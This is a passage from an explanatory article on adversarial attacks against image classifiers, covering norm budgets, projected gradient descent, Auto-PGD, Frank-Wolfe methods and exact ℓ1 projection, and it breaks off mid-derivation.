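# Keeping adversarial perturbations within a norm bound, and comparing attack methods fairly

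## What an attack must do, and what limits it

An adversarial attack starts from an input that a machine-learning model classifies correctly and searches for a slightly changed version that the model gets wrong. Researchers use attacks mostly to measure robustness. If a thorough search finds no damaging change below a certain size, that is evidence, though not proof, that the model is robust to changes of that size. The limit is usually a bound on the change's norm, and staying within it is easy for some norms and hard for others. Comparing attacks is also hard, because they were built for different norms and goals, and some need a hundred times more computation than others. Nearly all of these methods were developed on image classifiers, whose inputs are numbers that can change by tiny amounts.

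### Classifier, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes a list x of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually between 0 and 1. It returns a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y, so it is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

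Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input x to increase it. Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to x, a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one coordinate of x rises. An attack that computes this gradient is called white-box because it needs access to the model's parameters. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs.

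Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then changed every coordinate of the image by 0.007, up where the gradient was positive and down where it was negative. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The change corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a human eye.

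Goodfellow and his co-authors used a linear model to explain why such small perturbations are enough. Suppose a class score is the dot product w·x of the input x with a list of weights w. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the score by w·δ. If each of the d coordinates moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·m·d, where m is the average absolute weight. The largest change to any one coordinate is still ε, but the effect on the score grows with d. A 32×32 colour image has d = 3,072, so moving each value by 8/255 shifts the score by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

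Random noise does far less damage, because its contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues measured the difference on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. For one network with two hidden layers, they found perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel that made the network misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produced an error rate of 0%, and a standard deviation of 0.3 produced 5%. So an attack has to search for adversarial perturbations, because sampling at random around an image would miss almost all of them.

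### Norms and the box

"Small" can mean several things. Four measures dominate the literature, and a perturbation of only three coordinates, δ = (0.3, −0.1, 0.05), is enough to tell them apart:

| Norm | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change to any coordinate | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 | √(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.05²) = √0.1025 | about 0.32 |
| ℓ1 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 | 0.45 |
| ℓ0 | number of coordinates that change | 3 |

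(Strictly speaking, ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling δ leaves it at 3, but everyone in the field calls it one.) Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. The perturbation in the table is larger than (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2 and ℓ1. An attack that is good at finding small ℓ∞ perturbations may therefore look poor when measured in ℓ1, which is one reason comparisons across norms go wrong.

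The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that a perturbation may have. The image format also requires every coordinate of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1, which is called the box constraint. The inputs that satisfy both limits make up the feasible set. For example, if x = (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) and δ is the perturbation from the table, x + δ is (1.1, 0.4, 0.25), whose first coordinate is too large. Reducing it to 1 shrinks the perturbation to (0.2, −0.1, 0.05), which has an ℓ1 norm of 0.35. Under an ℓ1 budget of 0.45, this leaves 0.1 unused, which matters a good deal for ℓ1 attacks.

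### Two goals

Attacks solve one of two optimisation problems. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the worst input within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

A minimum-norm attack has no ε. It looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error at all:

minimise ‖δ‖p over δ, subject to prediction(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calls the solutions "constrained" and "optimized" perturbations respectively. The minimum-norm problem is the older of the two in this literature. Szegedy and colleagues posed it in 2013 with the ℓ2 norm and the box constraint. They also chose in advance which wrong class the model should predict, which makes an attack targeted. An untargeted attack, as in the formulas above, accepts any wrong class.

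The fixed-budget problem uses the loss as a substitute for the error, which is what the attacker cares about. The prediction jumps from one class to another and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to follow. The loss varies smoothly and its gradient usually points toward an error, but a higher loss does not always mean an error. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a mistake, because the correct class then has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class must have more. A loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer. Between those values either can happen, so an attack can raise the loss for many steps without changing the predicted class.

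Following the gradient soon carries a fixed-budget attack out of the feasible set. The standard remedy is projection, which replaces the stray point u by the nearest point of the feasible set S:

P_S(u) = the z in S that minimises ‖u − z‖2.

The distance in this formula is Euclidean even when the budget is in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. For example, suppose x = (0.95, 0.5), the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, and a gradient step lands on u = (1.2, 0.53). The budget allows the first coordinate to range from 0.85 to 1.05, but the box caps it at 1. The second coordinate can range from 0.4 to 0.6, so 0.53 stays unchanged. The projection is therefore (1, 0.53). Alternating gradient steps with projections gives projected gradient descent, the standard fixed-budget attack. Under ℓ∞, each coordinate has its own limits, so projection is just clipping. An ℓ1 budget is shared across coordinates, so the right value for one depends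 on how much of the budget goes to the others.

### From distances to a robustness curve

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that the model still gets right whatever perturbation of norm at most ε an attacker adds. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it in terms of the smallest successful perturbation of each input, δ*(x):

ρ(ε) = the share of inputs x with ‖δ*(x)‖p > ε.

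Plotting ρ against ε gives the robustness curve. Suppose a model correctly classifies all three inputs in a test set, and their smallest successful perturbations have norms 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Robust accuracy is 100% for any ε below 0.2, then drops to 67% at 0.2, 33% at 0.5 and zero at 0.9, as an attacker becomes able to break each input in turn. These three norms determine the whole curve. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), producing it takes no further attacks, only sorting the norms and sweeping a threshold across them.

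A fixed-budget attack on the same inputs with ε = 0.6 breaks two of them. The resulting figure of 33% is correct, but it is only one point on the curve. It doesn't show whether the two inputs would have been broken at 0.01 or only at 0.59. To recover the rest of the curve, one can repeat the attack at every budget of interest or do a binary search over ε for each input, as Dong and colleagues did. Either method multiplies the computation several times, and a fair comparison between the two kinds of attack has to account for that.

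### Why a weak attack flatters the model

All of this assumed that the attack finds the true minimum or the true worst case, which it generally cannot do. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, that computing exact robust accuracy for ℓp budgets is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Real attacks therefore only approximate the answer. Anyone can check an adversarial example that an attack finds, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is thus an upper bound on the true figure.

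A weak minimum-norm attack on the same three inputs might find perturbations of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 when 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would have been enough. At ε = 0.6 the measured robust accuracy is then 67%, twice the true value. At ε = 0.25 it is 100%, which makes the model look invulnerable. Scionis and colleagues stress that a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that we cannot tell which from the score alone. Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy instead, by proving that no perturbation within ε can change certain predictions. Croce and colleagues leave these methods out of their leaderboard because their bounds are often far too low, especially for models whose training did not include the certification.

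This is a recurring problem in the field. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 defences that three follow-up papers showed to be less robust than originally reported. Some models also defeat attacks by making their gradients useless (gradient masking), but the adversarial examples still exist.

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that catch the worst cases, though passing them doesn't establish that an attack is strong. A larger budget should never lower an attack's success rate. Many small steps should beat one large step, and doubling the number of steps should make no difference if the attack has converged. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. No classifier can do better than guessing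 on that grey image, so better-than-chance accuracy at that budget means the attack is faulty.

### The usual budgets

Most published comparisons use CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. The usual budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, both of which RobustBench adopted. For ℓ1, *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) used the usual budget of 12. Croce and colleagues describe the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets as small enough that an image's true label should not change.

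The three numbers differ so much mainly because the norms add up changes differently. The ℓ∞ budget lets all 3,072 values move by 8 of their 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move every value by about 2.3 steps, or a single value by half the full range. An ℓ1 budget of 12 allows about one step everywhere, or twelve values moved from black to full brightness. None of the three resulting sets of images contains another. For example, a perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget on every value has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Robust accuracy of 60% under ℓ∞ is therefore not equivalent to 60% under ℓ2.

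### Why use ℓp bounds at all

A threat model specifies what an attacker may do, and critics have long objected that ℓp threat models describe hardly any real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or re-film a screen, and their viewers tolerate it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The norms are also poor measures of what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large perturbation in every ℓp norm. The complaint continues in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, which cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence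 of any real intruder using gradients to evade detection.

Defenders of the ℓp bound mostly concede these points. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" but argue that it is still useful, because a model that fails against tiny ℓp perturbations will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. That seems right for images, where a real attacker can usually make small pixel changes. It is less convincing for malware, where the attacker must keep the program working and may be unable to adjust the classifier's input features one by one. Carlini and colleagues also argue for searching for worst cases even when there is no attacker, because random testing can miss rare failures. A system that fails once in a billion random trials has a more than 99.9% chance of passing a million of them without a failure.

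For comparing attacks, the main advantage of a norm bound is that different research groups will compute the same norm for the same perturbation. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that such well-defined metrics make threat models reproducible and comparable across studies. They also make claims about robustness refutable. If researchers claim that a defence withstands all ℓ2 perturbations of norm up to 1.5, a single successful perturbation of norm 1.4 refutes the claim, but one of norm 1.6 does not.

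## Projected gradient descent under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms

The panda picture came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest fixed-budget attack. It computes a single gradient and moves every coordinate by the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y)).

The sign function maps positive numbers to 1, negative numbers to −1, and zero to 0. A single step of ε times the sign of the gradient therefore moves each coordinate of the original input by at most ε. The result stays within an ℓ∞ budget of ε without projection and only needs clipping to the valid input range.

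Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula by approximating the loss near x as L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, which is linear in δ, where g is the gradient at x. For logistic regression, which separates two classes with one linear score, the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget despite the approximation. With ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

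FGSM takes a single long step, which can overshoot because deep networks are only roughly linear. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast rather than optimal. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested it on targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. It succeeded on 21.5% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, and on 1.2% of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, at ε = 0.05. Attacks that took several steps succeeded on every image in both sets.

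### The best small step under each norm

Whether an attack should step along the gradient g or its sign depends on the norm that limits the step. Suppose a step v can have size at most α, measured in the same norm as the budget. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the best step maximises g·v subject to ‖v‖p ≤ α. Optimisation textbooks call this steepest ascent, and the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018) define the steps of FGSM and PGD this way.

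Under ℓ∞, each coordinate has its own limit, |v_i| ≤ α, so the problem splits into d separate ones. The product g_i·v_i is largest when v_i has size α and the same sign as g_i. Hence

v = α·sign(g), with a predicted gain of α‖g‖1.

Under ℓ2, the coordinates share one allowance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·v ≤ ‖g‖2·‖v‖2 ≤ α‖g‖2, and a step reaches that limit only if it has length α and points along g. Hence

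v = α·g/‖g‖2, with a predicted gain of α‖g‖2.

For a gradient g = (3, −1, 0.5) and step size α = 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), with a predicted gain of 0.45. The ℓ2 step is about (0.094, −0.031, 0.016), with a predicted gain of 0.32. The sign step moves the third coordinate as far as the first, though the third has a sixth of the effect. This extra movement doesn't increase the step's ℓ∞ length, but it does increase its ℓ2 length, which is 0.173. The sign step therefore gains only 2.6 per unit of ℓ2 length, compared with 3.2 for the ℓ2 step.

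Both formulas discard the length of the gradient, whereas standard projected gradient descent in the optimisation literature keeps it. According to Chen and colleagues, the standard version works badly here because the gradient is small around a correctly classified input, so the attack needs a large step size to make progress. With that step size, the attack soon leaves the feasible set, and after projection it nearly stops moving. A normalised step always covers a distance of α, which also makes α easier to choose.

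### Many steps with a random start

For ℓ∞, the full update of projected gradient descent (PGD) is

x_{t+1} = P_S(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t, y))),

where S is the feasible set around the original input. Kurakin and colleagues had already taken repeated sign steps and clipped the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from a random point within the budget, and made the method a standard test of robustness. In pseudocode, with R random restarts of T steps each:

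```
for r = 1 to R:
    z ← x + a random perturbation of norm at most ε
    z ← project(z)
    for t = 1 to T:
        g ← gradient of L(z, y) with respect to z
        z ← z + α·sign(g)          (ℓ∞)
            or z + α·g/‖g‖₂        (ℓ2)
        z ← project(z)
        if the model misclassifies z: return z
return "no adversarial example found"
```

The random start makes the restarts differ, since every later step is deterministic. It also moves the attack away from x, where the gradient may be unusually small or misleading. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the model, so 40 steps with 20 restarts take about 1,600 passes for each image on which no restart succeeds.

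Adding attack steps can considerably lower a model's measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples (adversarial training) and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points. Networks trained against FGSM at large budgets learned to resist the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD.

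Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations. For each of five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the feasible set, but their final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find significantly better maxima. However, similar losses can still come with different predictions. On their MNIST model, 40 steps left an accuracy of 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with twenty. All the runs for an image also used the same kind of step, so a weakness in the step rule could have kept all of them from reaching higher losses.

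### Deriving the two projections

For ℓ∞, projection minimises the sum of (δ_i − u_i)² subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε, where u is the proposed perturbation. Each coordinate goes to the nearest value in its own interval:

δ_i = min(ε, max(−ε, u_i)).

Under the ℓ∞ norm, requiring inputs to stay in [0, 1] shortens the allowed interval for some coordinates. Coordinate i of the perturbed input must lie between max(x_i − ε, 0) and min(x_i + ε, 1), and clipping each coordinate to its interval gives the exact projection onto the set of inputs that satisfy both constraints.

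For ℓ2, suppose that ‖u‖2 is greater than ε. By the triangle inequality, any δ within the budget is at least ‖u‖2 − ε away from u. Shrinking u to length ε gives a point at exactly that distance, so it must be the nearest one:

δ = u·min(1, ε/‖u‖2).

The minimum leaves u unchanged when its norm is already within the bound. Clipping to the box comes afterwards. Because x lies in the box, clipping can only move a coordinate towards x, so the perturbation stays within the bound.

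In this example of one step, the original input is x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), and the gradient step gives δ = (0.3, −0.1, 0.05) before projection.

| | ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | ℓ2, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the proposed δ | 0.3 | 0.320 |
| δ after projection onto the budget | (0.1, −0.1, 0.05) | (0.187, −0.062, 0.031) |
| x + δ | (1, 0.4, 0.25) | (1.087, 0.438, 0.231) |
| x + δ after clipping to the box | (1, 0.4, 0.25) | (1, 0.438, 0.231) |
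| Norm of the final δ | 0.1 | 0.122 |

In the ℓ∞ column, the box changes nothing because 0.9 + 0.1 is exactly 1. In the ℓ2 column, rescaling multiplies every coordinate by 0.2/0.320, or about 0.625, and clipping then reduces the first coordinate again. The final perturbation has norm 0.122, although the bound allows 0.2. The nearest feasible perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.05), with norm 0.15, so rescaling and then clipping only approximates the projection, and the approximation is worse under ℓ1.

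### Why not shrink once at the end?

Under ℓ∞, an attack that runs without enforcing the bound and scales the perturbation down at the end leaves some of the allowed change unused, because scaling also shrinks coordinates that were already within the bound. With a bound of 0.1, scaling (0.3, −0.1, 0.05) gives (0.1, −0.033, 0.017), whereas clipping gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.05).

A deeper problem, which also affects ℓ2, is that an attack that leaves the feasible set computes its gradients outside it, where they may not lead to a strong permitted perturbation. For example, if a perturbation has two coordinates, the loss is δ₁ + 4δ₂², and the ℓ2 budget is 0.1 with no box constraint, then the worst permitted perturbation is (0.1, 0), with a loss of 0.1. The gradient is (1, 8δ₂), which points mostly along the first coordinate when δ₂ is small and almost entirely along the second when δ₂ is large. An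 attack that starts at (0, 0.01) and never projects therefore moves mainly along the second coordinate. After enough steps, scaling its perturbation back to length 0.1 gives a point close to (0, 0.1), where the loss is only 0.04. PGD from the same start stays in the region where the gradient's first component is larger, and converges to (0.1, 0).

A third option is to take steps so short that the attack can never leave the norm ball. If an attack starts from x and takes T sign steps of size ε/T, no coordinate can move by more than ε. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that the step size then depends on the total number of steps, so an attacker who wants to try a different number has to start again. A coordinate also reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, because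 it needs all T steps in the same direction to move by ε.

### When the step size is wrong

PGD usually keeps the step size α fixed. Suppose the best value for one coordinate's perturbation is 0.03, the loss falls off evenly on either side, and α is 0.02. Starting from zero, the perturbation goes to 0.02, then alternates between 0.04 and 0.02 for as long as the attack runs, never getting closer than 0.01 to the best value. Much smaller steps progress too slowly. Twenty steps of ε/100 cover only a fifth of the distance from x to the edge of the budget.

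Tao and colleagues explain what goes wrong. Since sign(g_i) equals g_i/|g_i|, a sign step of size α is an ordinary gradient step in which coordinate i has its own step size, α/|g_i|. Sign-PGD is therefore a projected gradient method with an unusual rule for step sizes. Normally an attack slows down as it approaches a smooth maximum, because the gradient shrinks. In sign-PGD the step size grows by the same factor, which cancels the slowdown. The attack may then fail to converge even on convex problems, where optimisation theory gives its strongest guarantees.

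Their first remedy is AdaGrad, a method from ordinary machine-learning optimisation. It divides each coordinate's gradient by the root mean square of all that coordinate's gradients so far, then multiplies the result by α/√t at step t. In the example above, the gradient always has the same size, so the steps shrink as 0.02, 0.014, 0.012, 0.010 and the coordinate closes in on 0.03. Tao and colleagues also build a version with momentum, which blends earlier gradients into the current direction. They prove that it converges on convex problems, but the proof does not apply to deep networks, which are not convex. Their experiments mainly measure how often adversarial examples made on one network fool another, rather than how well the method finds the worst perturbation for a single model. The defect does not harm a coordinate whose best value lies at the edge of its interval, since projection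 holds it there whatever the step size.

### Auto-PGD

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blame PGD's fixed step size and two problems that follow from it. The loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer makes it look stronger than it is. PGD also does not adjust when progress stops. With their replacement, Auto-PGD, the user sets only the number of steps.

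It begins with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole ℓ∞ interval at once, and checks progress at fixed points in the run. The first check comes after 22% of the steps. Each gap after that is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

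- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Between steps 22 and 41, for instance, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss to satisfy the 75% rule. The second condition detects an attack whose loss makes many small rises and an occasional large drop without ever exceeding its previous maximum.

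After every halving, Auto-PGD goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Large early steps explore the feasible set, and small later ones refine the best point found. If every checkpoint up to step 93 triggers a halving, the step size ends at ε/64. With a budget of 8/255, that means going from 16/255 to an eighth of 1/255. The update also has momentum. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, the next point is

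x_{t+1} = P_S(x_t + 0.75·(z − x_t) + 0.25·(x_t − x_{t−1})).

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε to ε/100, on models including the MNIST and CIFAR-10 ones that Mądry and colleagues had trained. Auto-PGD reached the highest loss on every model in this comparison. That counts against the conjecture that PGD's maxima are about as good as gradient-based methods can find, though the gap is not enormous.

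On a wider set of 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, Croce and Hein gave Auto-PGD the same number of steps as six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest single version of PGD, which had momentum and a step size of ε/4, so a well-chosen fixed step size loses less than a point on average. But nobody knows the right step size for a new model in advance, and trying several multiplies the computation. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD lost had masked gradients, and an extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best on them. Croce and Hein handle such models by combining Auto-PGD with other kinds of attack.

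### Watching an attack step by step

If PGD can stall, its path may be more informative than its final result. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on three small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale images of clothing. One network was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. To measure robust accuracy, Durgule ran 20 steps of size ε/4 from three random starts on all 10,000 test images. The recorded paths came from a single random start on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

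| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss rose almost identically on the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this similarity with the gap of nearly 60 points in the last column and concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks have nearly the same robust accuracy, so similar curves are to be expected. Loss curves at ε = 0.2 are needed to support the conclusion properly.

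Durgule measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At the first step it averaged 0.76 on the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 on the one trained at 0.2. The network with the less steady gradients withstood the larger budget far better, so steady gradients don't necessarily indicate a robust model. Erratic gradients don't prove gradient masking either, since adversarial training with a large budget can apparently produce them too.

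Durgule found that the networks differed most clearly in the number of steps before the first error. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, the network trained at 0.1 failed at scattered times, and the network trained at 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps. However, the two adversarially trained networks cannot differ much at ε = 0.1, because the robust accuracies in the table imply that about 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images remain so under attack. These results come from one small architecture on one dataset. The loss levelled off before step 20, which Durgule interprets as a sign that the attack had roughly converged. Given what Croce and Hein found about plateaus, the attack might equally have stalled, and only a stronger attack on the same networks could show which happened.

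### Frank-Wolfe attacks

It is possible to keep a perturbation within the budget without ever projecting it. The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, uses the gradient to choose a target inside the budget and then moves part of the way there. At each step it solves a linear subproblem,

maximise g·v subject to ‖v‖p ≤ ε,

and then mixes the solution with the current perturbation:

δ ← (1 − γ)·δ + γ·v, with γ between 0 and 1.

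An ℓp ball with p ≥ 1 is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The new δ lies on the segment between the old δ and v, so it is also in the ball.

The subproblem is the steepest-ascent problem with the full budget ε in place of the small step α. Chen and colleagues solve it for general p using Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz. In their solution, the size of v_i is proportional to |g_i|^(1/(p−1)). At p = 2 the exponent is 1, and v points along the gradient. As p grows, the exponent falls to 0 and all coordinates of v become equal in size. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and v concentrates on the coordinate where the gradient is largest in magnitude.

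| Norm | Solution v | For g = (3, −1, 0.5), ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε·sign(g) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) |
| ℓ2 | ε·g/‖g‖2 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) |
| ℓ1 | ε·sign(g_i) at the coordinate with the largest gradient, zero elsewhere | (0.1, 0, 0) |

A common choice for γ at step k, counting from zero, is 2/(k + 2), which gives 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) instead uses a line search, which tries points along the segment. Under ℓ∞, a single step with γ = 1 is FGSM. The iterates must also stay inside the box, and Chen and colleagues clip to it after each step, so the method avoids projection only for the norm constraint.

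Chen and colleagues argue that Frank-Wolfe finds smaller perturbations than PGD because the factor (1 − γ) keeps pulling δ back towards zero. In their targeted ImageNet attacks with ε = 0.05, the average ℓ∞ norm was 0.019 for Frank-Wolfe and 0.049 for PGD. Frank-Wolfe also needed fewer steps, 4.8 against 8.7. On MNIST the margins were narrower, with norms of 0.256 against 0.277 and 3.3 steps against 6.2. But when attacks are compared at a fixed ε, a perturbation well inside the bound counts the same as one at its edge, and both methods succeeded on every image. The experiment therefore shows that Frank-Wolfe is quicker on these undefended models, but it can't show which attack would succeed on more images against a robust one.

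Frank-Wolfe avoids projection, but this saves little under ℓ∞ or ℓ2, where clipping or rescaling takes little computation compared with a pass through the network. The case for Frank-Wolfe is stronger under ℓ1, where projection has no such simple formula. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) ran ten steps of PGD and ten of Frank-Wolfe on a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% accuracy, using an ℓ1 budget of 64/255. PGD reduced accuracy to 94.19% and Frank-Wolfe to 92.08%. PGD changed 2,957 of the 3,072 input values on average, while Frank-Wolfe changed 2.8, because each of its steps adds at most one new coordinate. Versions of Frank-Wolfe with momentum, or with extra steps that remove badly chosen coordinates, did no better than the plain method.

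Frank-Wolfe does better in those figures, but the PGD attack it is compared with is very weak. The budget is about 0.25, nearly fifty times smaller than the usual ℓ1 budget of 12, and the PGD attack spread it across almost every value in the image, so each value barely changed. A PGD attack that concentrated its steps on a few coordinates would be a fairer comparison.

The reported speeds should be read with the same caution. Frank-Wolfe took 0.013 seconds per image and PGD took 1.3, but most of this hundredfold gap must come from how the programs ran, for example how many images they processed at once, rather than from projection. FGSM and a single Frank-Wolfe step each compute one gradient, and FGSM has no ℓ1 projection to perform, yet FGSM took 0.154 seconds and the Frank-Wolfe step took 0.0013. On a vision transformer with a hundred times as many parameters, five steps took 1.94 seconds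 with Frank-Wolfe and 2.09 with PGD.

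## The ℓ1 norm on images: exact and approximate projection

An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, so neither clipping each coordinate nor rescaling the whole perturbation gives the nearest permitted point. The first ℓ1 versions of PGD projected correctly onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped the result to the valid pixel range. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein show that this clipping leaves part of the budget unused, sometimes a large part. They derive an exact projection onto the set that satisfies both constraints and use it in a new attack, ℓ1-Auto-PGD. With this attack, they found that many of the models they tested were less robust than their developers had reported. Exact projection helps, but much of the attack's advantage seems to come from its other features.

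### Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball

Leave the box aside at first, and let u be a proposed perturbation whose ℓ1 norm exceeds ε. Projection minimises the sum of (δ_i − u_i)² subject to |δ_1| + … + |δ_d| ≤ ε. If a coordinate has already shrunk by s, shrinking it further raises the sum at a rate of 2s. The cheapest way to lose a given amount of ℓ1 norm is therefore to shrink every coordinate by the same amount λ, and any coordinate smaller than λ goes to zero:

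δ_i = sign(u_i)·max(|u_i| − λ, 0).

ℓ2 projection, by contrast, keeps every coordinate.

To find λ, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, use a standard algorithm that Duchi and colleagues derived in 2008. Sort the absolute values of u from largest to smallest and call them s_1, s_2, …, s_d. If exactly k coordinates survive, their shrunken sizes must add up to ε, so

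λ_k = (s_1 + … + s_k − ε)/k.

The right k is the largest one for which s_k is greater than λ_k. For example, if u = (0.3, −0.1, 0.05) and ε = 0.2, then λ_1 = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is less than s_1 = 0.3. With k = 2, λ_2 = (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1, which equals s_2 and would reduce the second coordinate to zero, so k = 2 is too large. Hence k = 1, λ = 0.1, and the projection is (0.2, 0, 0).

### Adding the box

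Suppose the original input is x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). Adding the projected perturbation (0.2, 0, 0) gives a first coordinate of 1.1, which clipping reduces to 1. The final perturbation is (0.1, 0, 0), which uses half the budget. The projection had already set the perturbation's other two coordinates to zero so that the whole budget could go to the first, but the box allows that coordinate to increase by only 0.1.

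An exact projection has to know in advance how far each coordinate can go. Let r_i be the room that coordinate i has in the direction of the proposed change: 1 − x_i if u_i is positive, and x_i if it is negative. The argument about equal shrinking still holds, except that a coordinate can now also stop at the edge of the box. Croce and Hein prove that the solution is

δ_i = sign(u_i)·max(0, min(|u_i| − λ, r_i)).

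If clipping u to the box already brings its norm within the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise λ solves the threshold equation

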